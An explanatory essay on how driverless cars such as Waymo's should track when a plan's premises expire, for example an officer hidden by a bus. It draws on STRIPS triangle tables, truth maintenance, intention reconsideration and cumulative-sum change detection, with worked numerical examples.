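TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had already assessed Waymo's First Responder Program, and Waymo announced the results in December 2024. According to Waymo (2024), the programme met industry standards for emergency response protocols, judged against best-practice guidelines from the engineering society SAE. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes a statement that TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests of the cars' ability to recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. A report by The Verge, reproduced in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pass Emergency Vehicle Review*, went further and stated without qualification that the cars "know how to respond to hand signals".

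Fifteen months later, police and firefighters signalled to a line of these cars for several minutes, but the cars did not respond. The evaluation and the complaints can still both be accurate, mainly because they are about different things.

A first responder programme consists largely of a guide, training sessions and a way for an officer to reach the company and move a car. Most of this matters only once the driving has gone wrong. It worked roughly as intended on Nueces Street, where the officer knew to scan the code and had the car out of the way within three minutes. The same firm's later audits of Waymo's remote assistance and its case for the system's safety were similar. In Waymo (2025), the company's chief safety officer described the purpose as verifying "methods and processes". Verifying these does not establish that the software will interpret a firefighter's actions correctly.

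The closed-course tests are better evidence that a car *can* follow an officer's directions than of how often it will. If the software handled 95% of scenes correctly, it would get through ten staged scenes without a mistake about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.6. On the road, with 300 scenes a week, it would average 15 failures. Staged scenes are also likely to be more orderly than real ones. In Austin, police and firefighters were both giving directions at night while ambulances queued behind the cars.

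The evaluation also covered the cars of 2024, which makes it old for this software. If Carroll is right about backsliding, some of the abilities that TÜV SÜD confirmed may have become less reliable since. Waymo would need to repeat the driving tests with each major release for a good result to be useful evidence about the cars now on the road.

### When the officer disappears from view

On 19 November 2026, the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another recall over junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Rivers reported that the recall appeared to cover the same cars as the closed-lane one, and the article's summary describes cars that failed to stay stopped for police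 hand signals. The car in the collision therefore probably stopped when the officer told it to, then set off again after something came between them.

If so, the car had recognised and obeyed the officer, which was the part that the Austin police complained about. Its mistake was to let the instruction lapse when the officer disappeared from view. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asked what happens when a car loses sight of the person directing traffic, and this collision seems to be an example.

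Failing to see an officer is evidence that the officer has left only if the car would otherwise expect to see one. In Bayesian terms, the car should multiply its odds that the officer is still there by this ratio:

*P*(no officer seen | officer still there) ÷ *P*(no officer seen | officer gone).

If a bus blocks the view, the probability of detecting no officer is 1 whether or not one is there, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that an officer is present shouldn't change. If the view is clear and the software detects a standing officer 98% of the time, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 1, so a single look that detects no officer cuts the odds to a fiftieth. A system that records both situations as "no officer detected" loses the information needed to update the odds correctly.

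While the bus is in the way, only the passing of time should weaken the belief, and here the car needs to keep track of two things. One is the officer's latest instruction. The other is the fact that an officer controls the junction at all. Say that an officer holds each stream of traffic for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to change the instruction at any moment. The chance that "stop" still stands after *s* hidden seconds is then *e*^(−*s*/30), which is 90% after three seconds and 37% after 30. But if officers stay at a junction for an hour on average, the chance that one is still in control after 30 seconds is above 99%. (Real officers are less random than this, but the gap between the two figures would survive a better model.)

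A car that stores only the instruction "stop" has little information to act on after half a minute and will probably go back to following the traffic light. If it also stores the fact that an officer is in control, it can correctly conclude that somebody is directing the junction and the current instruction is unknown, so a green light is not a reason to go.

A car can crash if its software drops the belief that an officer is directing traffic too early. Suppose an officer raises a palm to hold the car at a green light while cross traffic goes through. A bus then blocks the car's view of the officer for four seconds. The software no longer detects the officer, detects the green light, and sends the car into the path of drivers whom the officer has just waved on and who aren't expecting anyone from the side.

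A collision in Austin in May 2026 had some of these features. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's filing with the regulator. A Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and went in. An officer then directed a passenger car into the junction from another side, and the two cars collided as the Waymo, moving at 8 miles an hour, slowed to yield. Nobody reported an injury. The filing doesn't connect the crash to the recall or mention a hidden officer, and an officer may also have waved the Waymo on. Still, the crash illustrates a danger of driving by ordinary rules at such a junction. A gap in the cross traffic normally means that it is safe to go, but here an officer may have made the gap for another driver.

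Keeping a belief too long can be just as dangerous when the instruction was to go. Suppose the officer waves a line of cars through a red light, and a delivery truck then hides the officer from the third car. Over the next five seconds, the officer turns, stops that line and waves an ambulance out of the side street. The third car still has "go" in its world model, so it drives through the red light and into the ambulance's path.

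Instructions to stop and to go are about equally likely to have expired when the officer has been out of sight for about the same time. Obeying an expired "go" is more dangerous, because the car may hit somebody, whereas obeying an expired "stop" usually just delays it. A reasonable rule is for the car to keep obeying an instruction to stop after it loses sight of the officer, but to check again before acting on an instruction to go, at the latest when it reaches the stop line.

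Similar reasoning applies to doubts about who is giving the instruction. Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The person's authority hardly matters when the signal is to stop, since a bystander who holds up a hand may have seen a child in the road, and stopping for a prankster wastes a few seconds. The car should require much better evidence of authority before it obeys a signal to go.

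However, a car can't keep obeying an officer's "stop" forever, or it will become another stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance. The software needs a way to tell when the instruction has expired. A clear view of the empty spot where the officer stood would be good evidence, and so would a full cycle of the lights in which drivers on every side obey them again. The software should also accept a wave from a different officer, because officers relieve each other and whoever is in control of the junction can change the instruction.

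Waymo has not described how its 6 November update handles a hidden officer. If the update only makes the cars wait longer, it should prevent collisions like the one behind the recall but could also cause more blockages like the one at Guadalupe. To find out whether it was an improvement overall, NHTSA would need to ask for both the number of collisions at junctions under manual control and the time that cars spend blocking those junctions.

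## Which premises a plan should watch

When a car stops tracking the officer behind the bus, it loses a fact that its next move depends on. But it can't track everything. Robotics researchers addressed this problem more than fifty years ago by deriving the list of facts to watch from the plan itself.

### The triangle table

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot that pushed boxes around seven rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand), the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. For example, going through a door from room 1 to room 2 requires the robot to be in room 1, adds the fact that it is in room 2 and deletes the fact that it is in room 1.

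The same scheme applies to a taxi trip. Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger and has a four-step plan that ends at a hotel.

| Step | What this step needs | What the plan needs from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the ramp | Car at pickup point | Car at pickup point, ramp open, exit open, hotel bay clear, passenger aboard |
| 2. Join the freeway | Car at ramp, ramp open | Car at ramp, ramp open, exit open, hotel bay clear, passenger aboard |
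| 3. Leave by the exit | Car on freeway, exit open | Car on freeway, exit open, hotel bay clear, passenger aboard |
| 4. Drop off | Car near hotel, hotel bay clear, passenger aboard | Car near hotel, hotel bay clear, passenger aboard |
| Goal | Passenger at hotel | Passenger at hotel |

A triangle table stores the information behind the right-hand column. It has a row for each step and one for the goal. Its leftmost column holds the initial facts that the plan uses, and each other column holds the facts that one step adds. A fact is repeated down its column until a later step deletes it. The filled cells form a triangle because a step can use only what earlier steps supplied. STRIPS marks the facts that the step or goal in each row relies on.

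PLANEX finds what the plan needs from step 3 onwards by taking row 3 and every row below it, but only the columns to the left of step 3's column. Fikes and colleagues called this block a kernel. The kernel excludes the car's arrival near the hotel, which step 3 will bring about, so the car doesn't have to check for it yet.

"Ramp open" drops out of the right-hand column after step 2, just as the park gate stopped mattering once the man with the parcel was through. "Passenger aboard" stays on the list until the last step, the only one that uses it. If the passenger gets out at a red light on the way to the ramp, the car could still complete the next two steps, but the trip would be pointless.

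After each action, PLANEX scans the table backwards from the goal until it finds a kernel whose facts are all true, then runs the step in that row. If the car fails to merge and is still at the ramp, the scan stops at row 2 and the car tries again. If a roadside crew has driven the car to the hotel's street, the scan stops at row 4 and PLANEX skips the freeway steps. When no kernel is true, STRIPS has to make a new plan.

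Fikes and colleagues also replaced particular objects in a stored plan with placeholders. If the robot found the door to its target room locked, PLANEX might reuse the plan to go round through another room. Similarly, a taxi whose plan referred to *an* exit near the hotel could continue to the next one.

They considered making a whole new plan after every step but rejected the idea because it would take too long. Their simplest test plan, which had four actions, took about three minutes to produce, including a minute to build the table.

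### Working back from the goal

Several later planners annotated their plans in a similar way. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, showed that all these annotations amount to one calculation, called regression, which starts at the goal and works backwards. For each action,

needed before = (needed after − what the action adds) ∪ the action's preconditions,

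as long as the action deletes nothing that is needed after it. If it does, no starting situation will make those steps work in that order.

The goal of the taxi plan is to have the passenger at the hotel. Dropping off adds that fact, so it comes off the list, and the preconditions of dropping off go on: "car near hotel", "bay clear" and "passenger aboard". Leaving by the exit adds "car near hotel", so that fact comes off the list, and "car on freeway" and "exit open" go on. Two more rounds give the top row of the table.

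The robot-control design by Albus also listed conditions for each task, but regression combines the conditions of all the remaining tasks. "Exit open" is therefore already on the car's list at the pickup point, where choosing another route is easy. A car that checked only the preconditions of its next step would not look for the closure until it was on the freeway.

However, PLANEX checks its list against the world model. If "ramp open" comes from the prior map and nothing has contradicted it, the check passes even if there are cones across the ramp. The later planner SIPE received new information as logical statements, according to *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, so its designers didn't have to solve the hard problem of deriving those statements from sensor data. Waymo's cars in Phoenix failed at that problem because they didn't recognise the closure signs, so even the best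 list of premises would not have stopped them.

The list also leaves open when to check each premise. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* objects to constant monitoring because it ignores the resources that checking uses, and because some failures are temporary. A traffic jam on a road that the car won't reach for several hours may have cleared by then. An overnight ramp closure is worth checking before the taxi sets off, since the answer will probably still be right when the car arrives. Checking the hotel's drop-off bay half an hour ahead is almost useless, because the bay could easily fill or clear in that time.

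### When the reason for a plan expires

Suppose the taxi took the freeway only because a bridge on a shorter route was closed, and the bridge has now reopened. Every fact in the table still holds and the plan still works, so no premise has expired in the strict sense, but the reason for choosing the plan is gone.

In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) had a planner monitor the reasons for its choices while it was still planning. Every time it made a choice, it set monitors on the facts that the chosen option needed and on facts that had counted against the alternatives. In one example, the planner chooses to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh because the weather is bad in Washington, the preferred place. It has to find another landing site if fog comes down on Pittsburgh, and it may switch to Washington if the weather there clears.

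They also monitored premises about every member of a group. In a military example, a plan to make a river impassable requires destroying every crossing that troops could use. If somebody discovers another bridge, each fact already on the planner's list remains true, but the plan has become inadequate. A taxi that has to check every lane for workers has the same problem when a new lane opens.

In their main experiment, Veloso and colleagues changed the world partway through planning to open a shortcut. The planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came late. In another test, they removed a fact that the first choice depended on, and the planner without monitors produced plans that could not work. They built these problems to contain the relevant changes, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would be useful.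 They also had not settled how the planner should decide whether a change justified switching. Dannenhauer and Cox later used the same kind of monitor to make a system's perception sensitive to changes that could affect its plans and goals.

Fritz and McIlraith addressed a narrower version of the problem, in which "best" means cheapest. Their planner keeps the alternatives it had considered by the end of its search, with a formula that calculates each one's cost from current facts. When a fact changes, the planner recalculates only the formulas that include it. They describe an agent that has to buy goods at one of two markets. With invented numbers, suppose the nearer market costs 10 to drive to and back and charges 5 per item, while the farther one costs 30 and charges 3. For *r* items the totals are 10 + 5*r* and 30 + 3*r*, so the nearer market is cheaper below ten items. If the order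 rises from 6 items to 14, the plan to use the nearer market still works, but it costs 80, compared with 72 at the farther one. The agent can ignore a price change at a market the planner never considered, because neither formula includes that price.

The tests covered 2,574 changes to shopping problems of this kind. Rechecking was on average 209 times faster than planning again, and was slower in only eight cases. It confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found it unworkable in 105. In the other 684 it warned that there might be a better plan, but about half of these warnings (340) were false alarms, since replanning found that the old plan was still the best.

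This follows from how the method works. Many of the stored alternatives are unfinished plans, and the planner gives each an optimistic estimate of its total cost. If none of these estimates is lower than the cost of the current plan, no alternative can beat it. If one is lower, that alternative may still cost more than the current plan, or prove impossible, once the planner completes it. So the agent can trust the method when it confirms the plan, provided that the agent's description of the world is right, but a warning is only a reason to check the plan again.

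*Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) extends the approach to changes that occur while the agent is still planning. This matters when planning is slow, because the plan may be out of date before the agent takes its first step.

### Which conclusions fall with an assumption

When a premise expires, the agent may also have to drop beliefs it inferred from that premise. The taxi may have inferred from "exit open" that it will arrive at 5.40, and from the arrival time that it can reach a charging station by six. Deleting "exit open" from the world model leaves both conclusions in place unless the software has recorded what they were inferred from.

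Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, keeps that record. It stores every belief with one or more justifications, each of which lists beliefs that must be held and beliefs that must *not* be held. "Exit open" might rest on "the map shows an exit", as long as the system doesn't hold "a crew has closed the exit". If the car detects the closure, that justification fails and "exit open" is no longer held. The system then follows the links forward and stops holding the beliefs about the arrival time and the charging slot. "Ramp open" stays because it has no link to the exit. A belief also stays if it has another justification that is still valid, for instance if the charging station has agreed to reserve the slot for whenever the car arrives.

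The second list lets an agent act on assumptions it hasn't confirmed. *An Assumption Based TMS* describes this as inferring something unless there is evidence to the contrary. The systems also save work by storing conclusions for reuse. The assumption-based version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it, so a program can compare several possible situations without withdrawing and restoring beliefs each time.

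For a car, truth maintenance would be most useful at the second of the four steps from mismatch to action, working out which premises the mismatch affects. It doesn't help with the first step, because the car's belief about the charging slot stays justified until something adds "a crew has closed the exit" to its beliefs.

### How often to reconsider

An agent with a good list of premises still has to decide how readily to reconsider its plan. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that it should usually keep the plan. Deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines its assumptions. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting can stop weighing the alternatives and work out how to get there, but it loses that benefit if it constantly reconsiders.

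In one agent design, a filter discards options that conflict with the existing plan. An override lets some of these options through when they involve a problem or opportunity that the designer has marked as important. One example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and sets off to replace the tube in a faulty display. If Rosie finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering the plan is well worth it. If the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take longer than the better choice would save. Rosie can sensibly ignore a slightly different spare tube that it finds on site.

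Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reopens a plan and bold when it doesn't, and they concede that no override can get every case right. An agent would have to know the result of reconsidering in advance to do it only when it leads to a worthwhile change, so the designer can only choose which mistakes to risk. The taxi's override should trigger when cones block the ramp, but probably not when another route is 20 seconds faster.

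David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the trade-off in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles. In their version, holes appeared at random and vanished after a while, and the agent scored by reaching them in time. It chose a hole, planned a path and started moving. A bold agent finished its path before reconsidering, a cautious one reconsidered after every step, and others were in between. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of the available points each agent won.

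When planning was slow and the grid changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious ones spent their time re-examining plans that were fine. As the grid changed faster, every agent's score fell, but the bold agents' scores fell further because they kept heading for holes that had vanished. When planning took almost no time, cautious agents lost little by re-examining their plans. Kinny and Georgeff also found that bold agents improved if they reconsidered after certain events, such as the disappearance of the target hole. This fits the triangle table, since the hole's existence is a premise of every remaining step.

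A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. Let an agent pause to reconsider every *T* seconds, at a cost of *c* seconds each time. Let relevant changes arrive at a rate of λ per second, and let each second spent on an expired plan cost *L*. A change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds on average, so the cost per second is about

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*L*). If *c* and *L* are both 1 and a relevant change comes every 1,000 seconds, the agent should reconsider about every 45 seconds. With a change every 40 seconds, the figure is nine. If changes are rare but an expired plan is 100 times as costly, because there are workers in the lane, it is about four and a half.

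The formula assumes that reconsidering reveals the change. Tileworld made a similar assumption, since its agents got accurate information about the grid without any effort. A driverless car can recompute its path many times a second, which makes it look like an extremely cautious agent. But if each computation starts from a prior map that shows the closed ramp as open, the car will choose that ramp every time.

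### No list of premises is complete

All these methods start from somebody's description of what each action requires. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that nobody can finish such a description, because a critic can always think of another condition. He called this the qualification problem. For example, you can cross a river in a rowing boat only if the boat has oars and doesn't leak, but the oars must also be the right size, and nothing can be holding the boat to the bottom.

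The most serious objection to monitoring by list is that the list misses any condition left out of the action descriptions. Fritz and McIlraith proved that their method continues only with plans that are still the best, but the proof assumes a complete description of how actions work. The taxi's table is incomplete, since it requires an open ramp for "join the freeway" but omits floodwater and a police officer waving traffic away. If an engineer left "no officer is directing traffic" out of the conditions for going through a green light, regression will never put it on the list.

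McCarthy's remedy was to have the agent assume that nothing abnormal is in the way unless it has evidence otherwise. The agent can then act without a list of every possible obstacle, but it still has to recognise evidence of an obstacle.

One practical reply is to watch for general signs that something is wrong, whatever the cause. If every car ahead passes the exit without using it, the taxi has reason to doubt its route before it knows whether the cause is a closure, a crash or a flood. Slow progress is another such sign. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) estimates after each action whether an agent has moved closer to its goal or to a situation it must pass through on the way. An action that does neither is probably not part of an optimal plan. The method is meant to detect whether an agent has abandoned a commitment,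 but a taxi could apply the same measure to its own trip. It might then notice that it had been circling a block for ten minutes, even if road closures were not on its list of premises to watch.

An agent can also check that each action has the effect it should. The designer has to predict only that effect, which is much easier than listing everything that could prevent it. *Execution Monitoring*, a survey by Fritz (2005), treats monitoring based on expectations as a separate class. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) applies monitors to goals that an agent adopted because its observations didn't match its expectations.

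For driverless cars, though, checking effects would miss some of the worst cases. Taking a ramp is expected to put the car on the freeway. A car that drives past a closure sign and up the ramp may still reach the freeway, so the check passes even though the action has become forbidden and dangerous. When the check fails, it can also be too late, as it would have been for the Cruise car that drove into wet concrete.

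A car therefore needs a list of the hazards engineers can foresee and general signs to detect the rest. General signs will produce more false alarms, since cars often pass an open exit. Deciding how much evidence should count as a change is a separate problem.

### Learned planners leave premises implicit

A planner trained on driving data may have no list of premises. It takes in sensor data and produces a path, and whatever it has learned about open ramps is spread across millions or billions of numerical weights. An engineer can't mark "ramp open" as false because there is no such entry. The planner may well respond to cones it can see, but it has no explicit record of the premises it relied on a minute ago.

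Some recent models write out part of their reasoning. Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA published in October 2025, produces a short written explanation along with a path for the next few seconds. The explanation is more useful for understanding a manoeuvre than for monitoring premises, because it tends to mention what the car is reacting to and leave out what the plan assumes. "Slow down for the cones" shows that the model has detected a closure, but when the car drives normally up a ramp, the explanation is unlikely to mention that the ramp is open. The explanation can also be inconsistent with the path. NVIDIA reported that further training made the two 37% more consistent, which implies that they didn't always agree before.

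In December 2025, Waymo described a model whose parts pass learned numerical representations to each other. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout. Other software can check these descriptions, so it could monitor a premise such as "this lane is open" if the model describes the lane correctly.

Learned policies can have explicit premises. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* promotes research that used regression and placeholders to learn policies that beat the best existing planners. Regression works backwards from the goal and yields rules with explicit conditions. But these methods start from a symbolic description of the problem, which a car has to produce from camera images and lidar.

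Engineers could still monitor a learned planner from outside. Its route usually comes from ordinary navigation software, which lists the ramp, the exit and the drop-off point separately, so a program could keep a table like the taxi's and check each entry against map updates and sensor data. Premises about how to drive each stretch are harder to recover. If a planner learned to go on green from millions of ordinary junctions, the premise "the light governs this junction" may not be listed anywhere, and an outside monitor will check it only if an engineer thought to add it.

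## How much evidence should count as a change

One reading that contradicts a premise is rarely a good reason to drop a plan, because it may be only a sensor error. A monitor therefore needs a rule for how much contradictory evidence justifies an alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms, in which the monitor reports a change when nothing relevant has changed. It also lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between a change and the agent's recognising it.

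*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The change is too small to see on a plot, but a standard test with its threshold set at 2 detected it 60 numbers later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th number.

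### The cumulative sum test

The test in that example is the cumulative sum test, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. Factories' existing control charts judged each measurement separately, so they were slow to detect small changes. Page's test adds up the evidence over time. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well, and the proofs that it was optimal came later.

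The test needs two probabilities for every possible observation *x*. One, *f*₀(*x*), is the probability of *x* if the premise still holds, and the other, *f*₁(*x*), is its probability if the premise has expired. The monitor keeps a score *W*, which starts at zero, and does the following at each observation:

1. Calculate ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), which is positive if the observation is more likely after a change and negative if it is less likely.
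2. Add the result to the score.
3. If the score is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the score has reached a threshold *h*, raise the alarm.

As a formula, the score after observation *n* is

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ))).

Suppose a car compares the road with its prior map once a second. The chance of a mismatch is 5% if the map is right, because of glare or a truck in the way, and 60% if the map is wrong. A mismatch then adds ln(0.6/0.05), or 2.48, to the score, and a match adds ln(0.4/0.95), or −0.86. If the car gets a mismatch, a match and two more mismatches, the score goes 2.48, 1.62, 4.10, 6.59. With a threshold of 5, the car detects a change at the fourth second.

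Resetting the score to zero makes the test fast. Without the reset, the score would fall by about 0.7 a second on average while the map was right, reaching around −2,500 after an hour. Once the map became wrong, the score would rise by only 1.145 a second, so the car would need about 37 minutes just to get back to zero.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference:

| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 12 |
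|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed average time between false alarms | At least 148 seconds | At least 45 hours |
| Calculated average time between false alarms | About 24 minutes | Roughly 200 hours |
| Delay by the quick formula | 4.4 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Calculated average delay | 5.4 seconds | About 11 seconds |
| Upper limit on average delay | 7.2 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Distance covered during the calculated delay at 29 metres a second | About 160 metres | About 310 metres |

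The guarantees come from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019), which shows that false alarms are on average at least *e*ʰ observations apart. The quick formula divides the threshold by 1.145, the average gain per second after a change, and is approximate because the score moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. Flynn and Yoo's upper limit allows for this. The calculated figures, which follow the possible paths of the score from zero, show that the guarantee is very cautious here. Two mismatches in a row give a score of 4.97, just short of the threshold of 5, so lowering the threshold to 4.9 would cut the time between false alarms from 24 minutes to about seven.

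These are averages, and a false alarm can come much sooner. The waiting time is roughly exponential, so if the average is 24 minutes, the chance of a false alarm during a ten-minute ride is about a third. With any fixed threshold, a false alarm is almost certain over a long enough period. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) deals with this by raising the threshold in proportion to the logarithm of time.

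Even at the higher threshold, a robotaxi company would have many false alarms. If 3,000 cars each drive 50 hours a week and monitor one premise, a false alarm every 200 hours of driving adds up to 750 a week. A car that monitors 20 premises with separate tests would have a false alarm about every ten hours.

### What the optimality results promise

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that simple rules of this kind approach the best possible performance as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then showed that Page's test is exactly optimal, however often the designer is willing to accept false alarms. (Xie and colleagues note that the exact result uses a slightly modified score.)

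Among all rules whose false alarms are on average at least γ observations apart, Page's test has the shortest average detection delay in the worst case. The worst case is the combination of change time and earlier observations that makes the average delay longest. For Page's test, this happens when the change arrives while the score is at zero.

The proof assumes that the designer knows both sets of probabilities, that the observations are independent, and that the probabilities switch abruptly and stay switched. It doesn't guarantee the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change, which no rule can achieve, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011). An alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts test, adds up the evidence for every possible starting time, whereas Page's test uses only the strongest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts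 Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that the Shiryaev-Roberts test has the shorter average delay when a change comes long after monitoring began, which is probably the more common case for a car that has been driving all evening.

Being optimal also doesn't make the delay short enough to be safe. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is about

ln γ ÷ *D*,

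where *D* is the average gain in score per observation after the change, 1.145 in the example. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs ln 10 ÷ 1.145, or two seconds, which is another 58 metres of road. To improve both at once, the car needs better evidence. If a wrong map produced a mismatch 90% of the time instead of 60%, *D* would double to about 2.4 and the quick formula would give a delay of five seconds at threshold 12. Pooling reports from many cars is another way to get more evidence.

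### Reacting in stages

With a single threshold, the car has to choose between reacting too often and reacting too late. It can avoid much of this problem by using several thresholds, each linked to a different response. As with the decision to enter a coned lane, a response is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the premise has expired, times the harm the response would then prevent is greater than the harm it would cause. With invented numbers, if slowing down causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 50, the car should slow as soon as *p* passes 2%. If giving up the exit causes 30 units and prevents 100, it should wait until *p* passes 30%.

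To use this rule, the car has to turn its score into a probability, which requires an initial estimate of how likely a change is. A score of *W* multiplies the odds of a change by roughly *e*ᵂ. This exaggerates the odds a little, because the score is calculated using whichever start time makes a change look most likely. If one ramp in a thousand is closed on a given night, a score of 5 gives a probability of about 13%, and a score of 12 gives over 99%. The car should slow down at 5 but keep its route. If the road authority has announced work in the area and the initial estimate is one in ten, a score of 5 already gives about 94%, and the car should give up the exit immediately.

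Slowing early helps even before the evidence is conclusive. Suppose the car reaches a score of 5 after 5.4 seconds, brakes gently from 29 to 20 metres a second, and its score reaches 12 about five seconds later. If it then brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, it will have travelled about 335 metres since the change first became detectable. Without the early slowdown, it would have travelled about 420 metres. The slower car also gets more observations per metre. If the first alarm was false, six matches in a row bring the score back to zero and the car can speed up again. Waymo's June remedy, which slows a car that may be in a construction zone, follows the same logic.

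An unnecessary slowdown every 24 minutes could still annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind. It would be tolerable if the car only eased off the accelerator, but probably not if it braked hard.

### Expiry by age

An agent can also stop trusting a fact because it is old, without any evidence that it has changed. Networking researchers measure this with the age of information. *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) is one of many papers that build on *Real-time status*, a 2012 conference paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser about how often a source should send updates. The age at time *t* is

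Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is the time at which the source generated the newest update that has arrived. If a camera takes a picture at noon and the picture arrives two seconds later, its age on arrival is two seconds, and it keeps growing until a newer picture gets through. By this measure, a prior map that a car downloaded last night may be three months old, because the surveyors drove the street three months ago. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser also showed that sending updates as often as possible can make the receiver's information older, since new updates have to queue behind old ones.

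How long a fact stays safe to use depends on how fast that kind of fact changes. By the formula used earlier for the hidden officer's instruction, a fact that changes at random at a rate of λ has a chance of *e*^(−λ*a*) of staying the same for a time *a*. An agent that accepts a risk ε of relying on an expired fact can use it for

*a* = −ln(1 − ε) ÷ λ,

which is close to ε/λ when ε is small. Here are the results for a 1% risk, with invented rates of change:

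| Fact | Average time between changes | Safe lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a lane line | 5 years | 18 days |
| Ramp is open | 30 days | 7 hours |
| Hotel bay is clear | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Colour of a traffic light | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Rechecking everything at the same interval would waste effort on the lane lines and miss most changes at the hotel. The rates of change can also vary over the day. If crews close ramps mainly after 9 p.m., a check made at 8 p.m. is much less reliable by 10 p.m. than a check made at noon is by 2 p.m. The acceptable risk also depends on the harm, so a car's limit might be 0.01% for a premise that protects road workers.

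Expiry by age works when the agent receives no observations, which is why software systems use it as leases. But most of the facts that expire are still true, so the agent spends a lot of effort confirming them. An agent that relies on age alone also can't react to a change that happens just after a check.

An older test by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev combines the two approaches. It keeps a probability *p* that the change has already happened. Before each observation it raises that probability to

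*p* + (1 − *p*)ρ,

where ρ is the chance of a change in any one step, and then it updates the result with the new evidence. If the car sees nothing, its suspicion grows with age alone. If it sees a clear, open ramp, the suspicion drops again. The weakness is that somebody has to supply ρ, and for rare events such as emergency closures a good estimate may be hard to get.

### Where the test breaks down

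The independence assumption is the easiest to violate. Suppose the car still gets false mismatches in 5% of seconds, but in runs of five, because each parked van or patch of glare affects several readings in a row. A run begins about every 100 seconds and adds 12.4 to the score, which is enough to cross the threshold of 12. False alarms therefore occur about every 100 seconds instead of the expected 200 hours. Taking readings ten times as often would not help much, because consecutive camera frames show almost the same thing.

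The usual correction is to calculate each probability given all the earlier observations. A second mismatch from the same van is then likely even if the map is right, so it adds little to the score. Xie and colleagues describe a proof that this version of the test also approaches the best possible delay under certain conditions. But the designer needs a model of how errors depend on earlier ones, and a wrong model can bring the false alarms back.

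Slow drift causes the opposite problem. In the example, the score tends to rise only if mismatches occur more than about 26% of the time. If fading paint raises the rate from 5% to 20%, the score still falls on average, and it reaches 12 only if enough mismatches happen to occur close together. An engineer could tune the test to a 20% rate instead. The quick formula then gives a detection time of about 86 seconds for the faded paint and about 16 seconds, up from ten, for the original, larger change. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline from recent data may never detect the fading, because the paint changes so little from one month to the next.

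Some changes become clearer with time, like cones that look larger as the car approaches. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts the cumulative sum test to such changes by using different probabilities for each step since the change began. A threshold of ln γ still keeps false alarms at least γ steps apart on average.

The car often has only a short time to decide. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that average delay may be the wrong measure when an alarm is useless after a certain moment. If a closure sign is visible for four seconds, a threshold of 12 can't trigger, because reaching 12 from zero takes at least five mismatches. A threshold of 5 would trigger in time in about 48% of cases. For a ramp, the chance of an alarm before the turn-off is therefore a better measure than the average delay.

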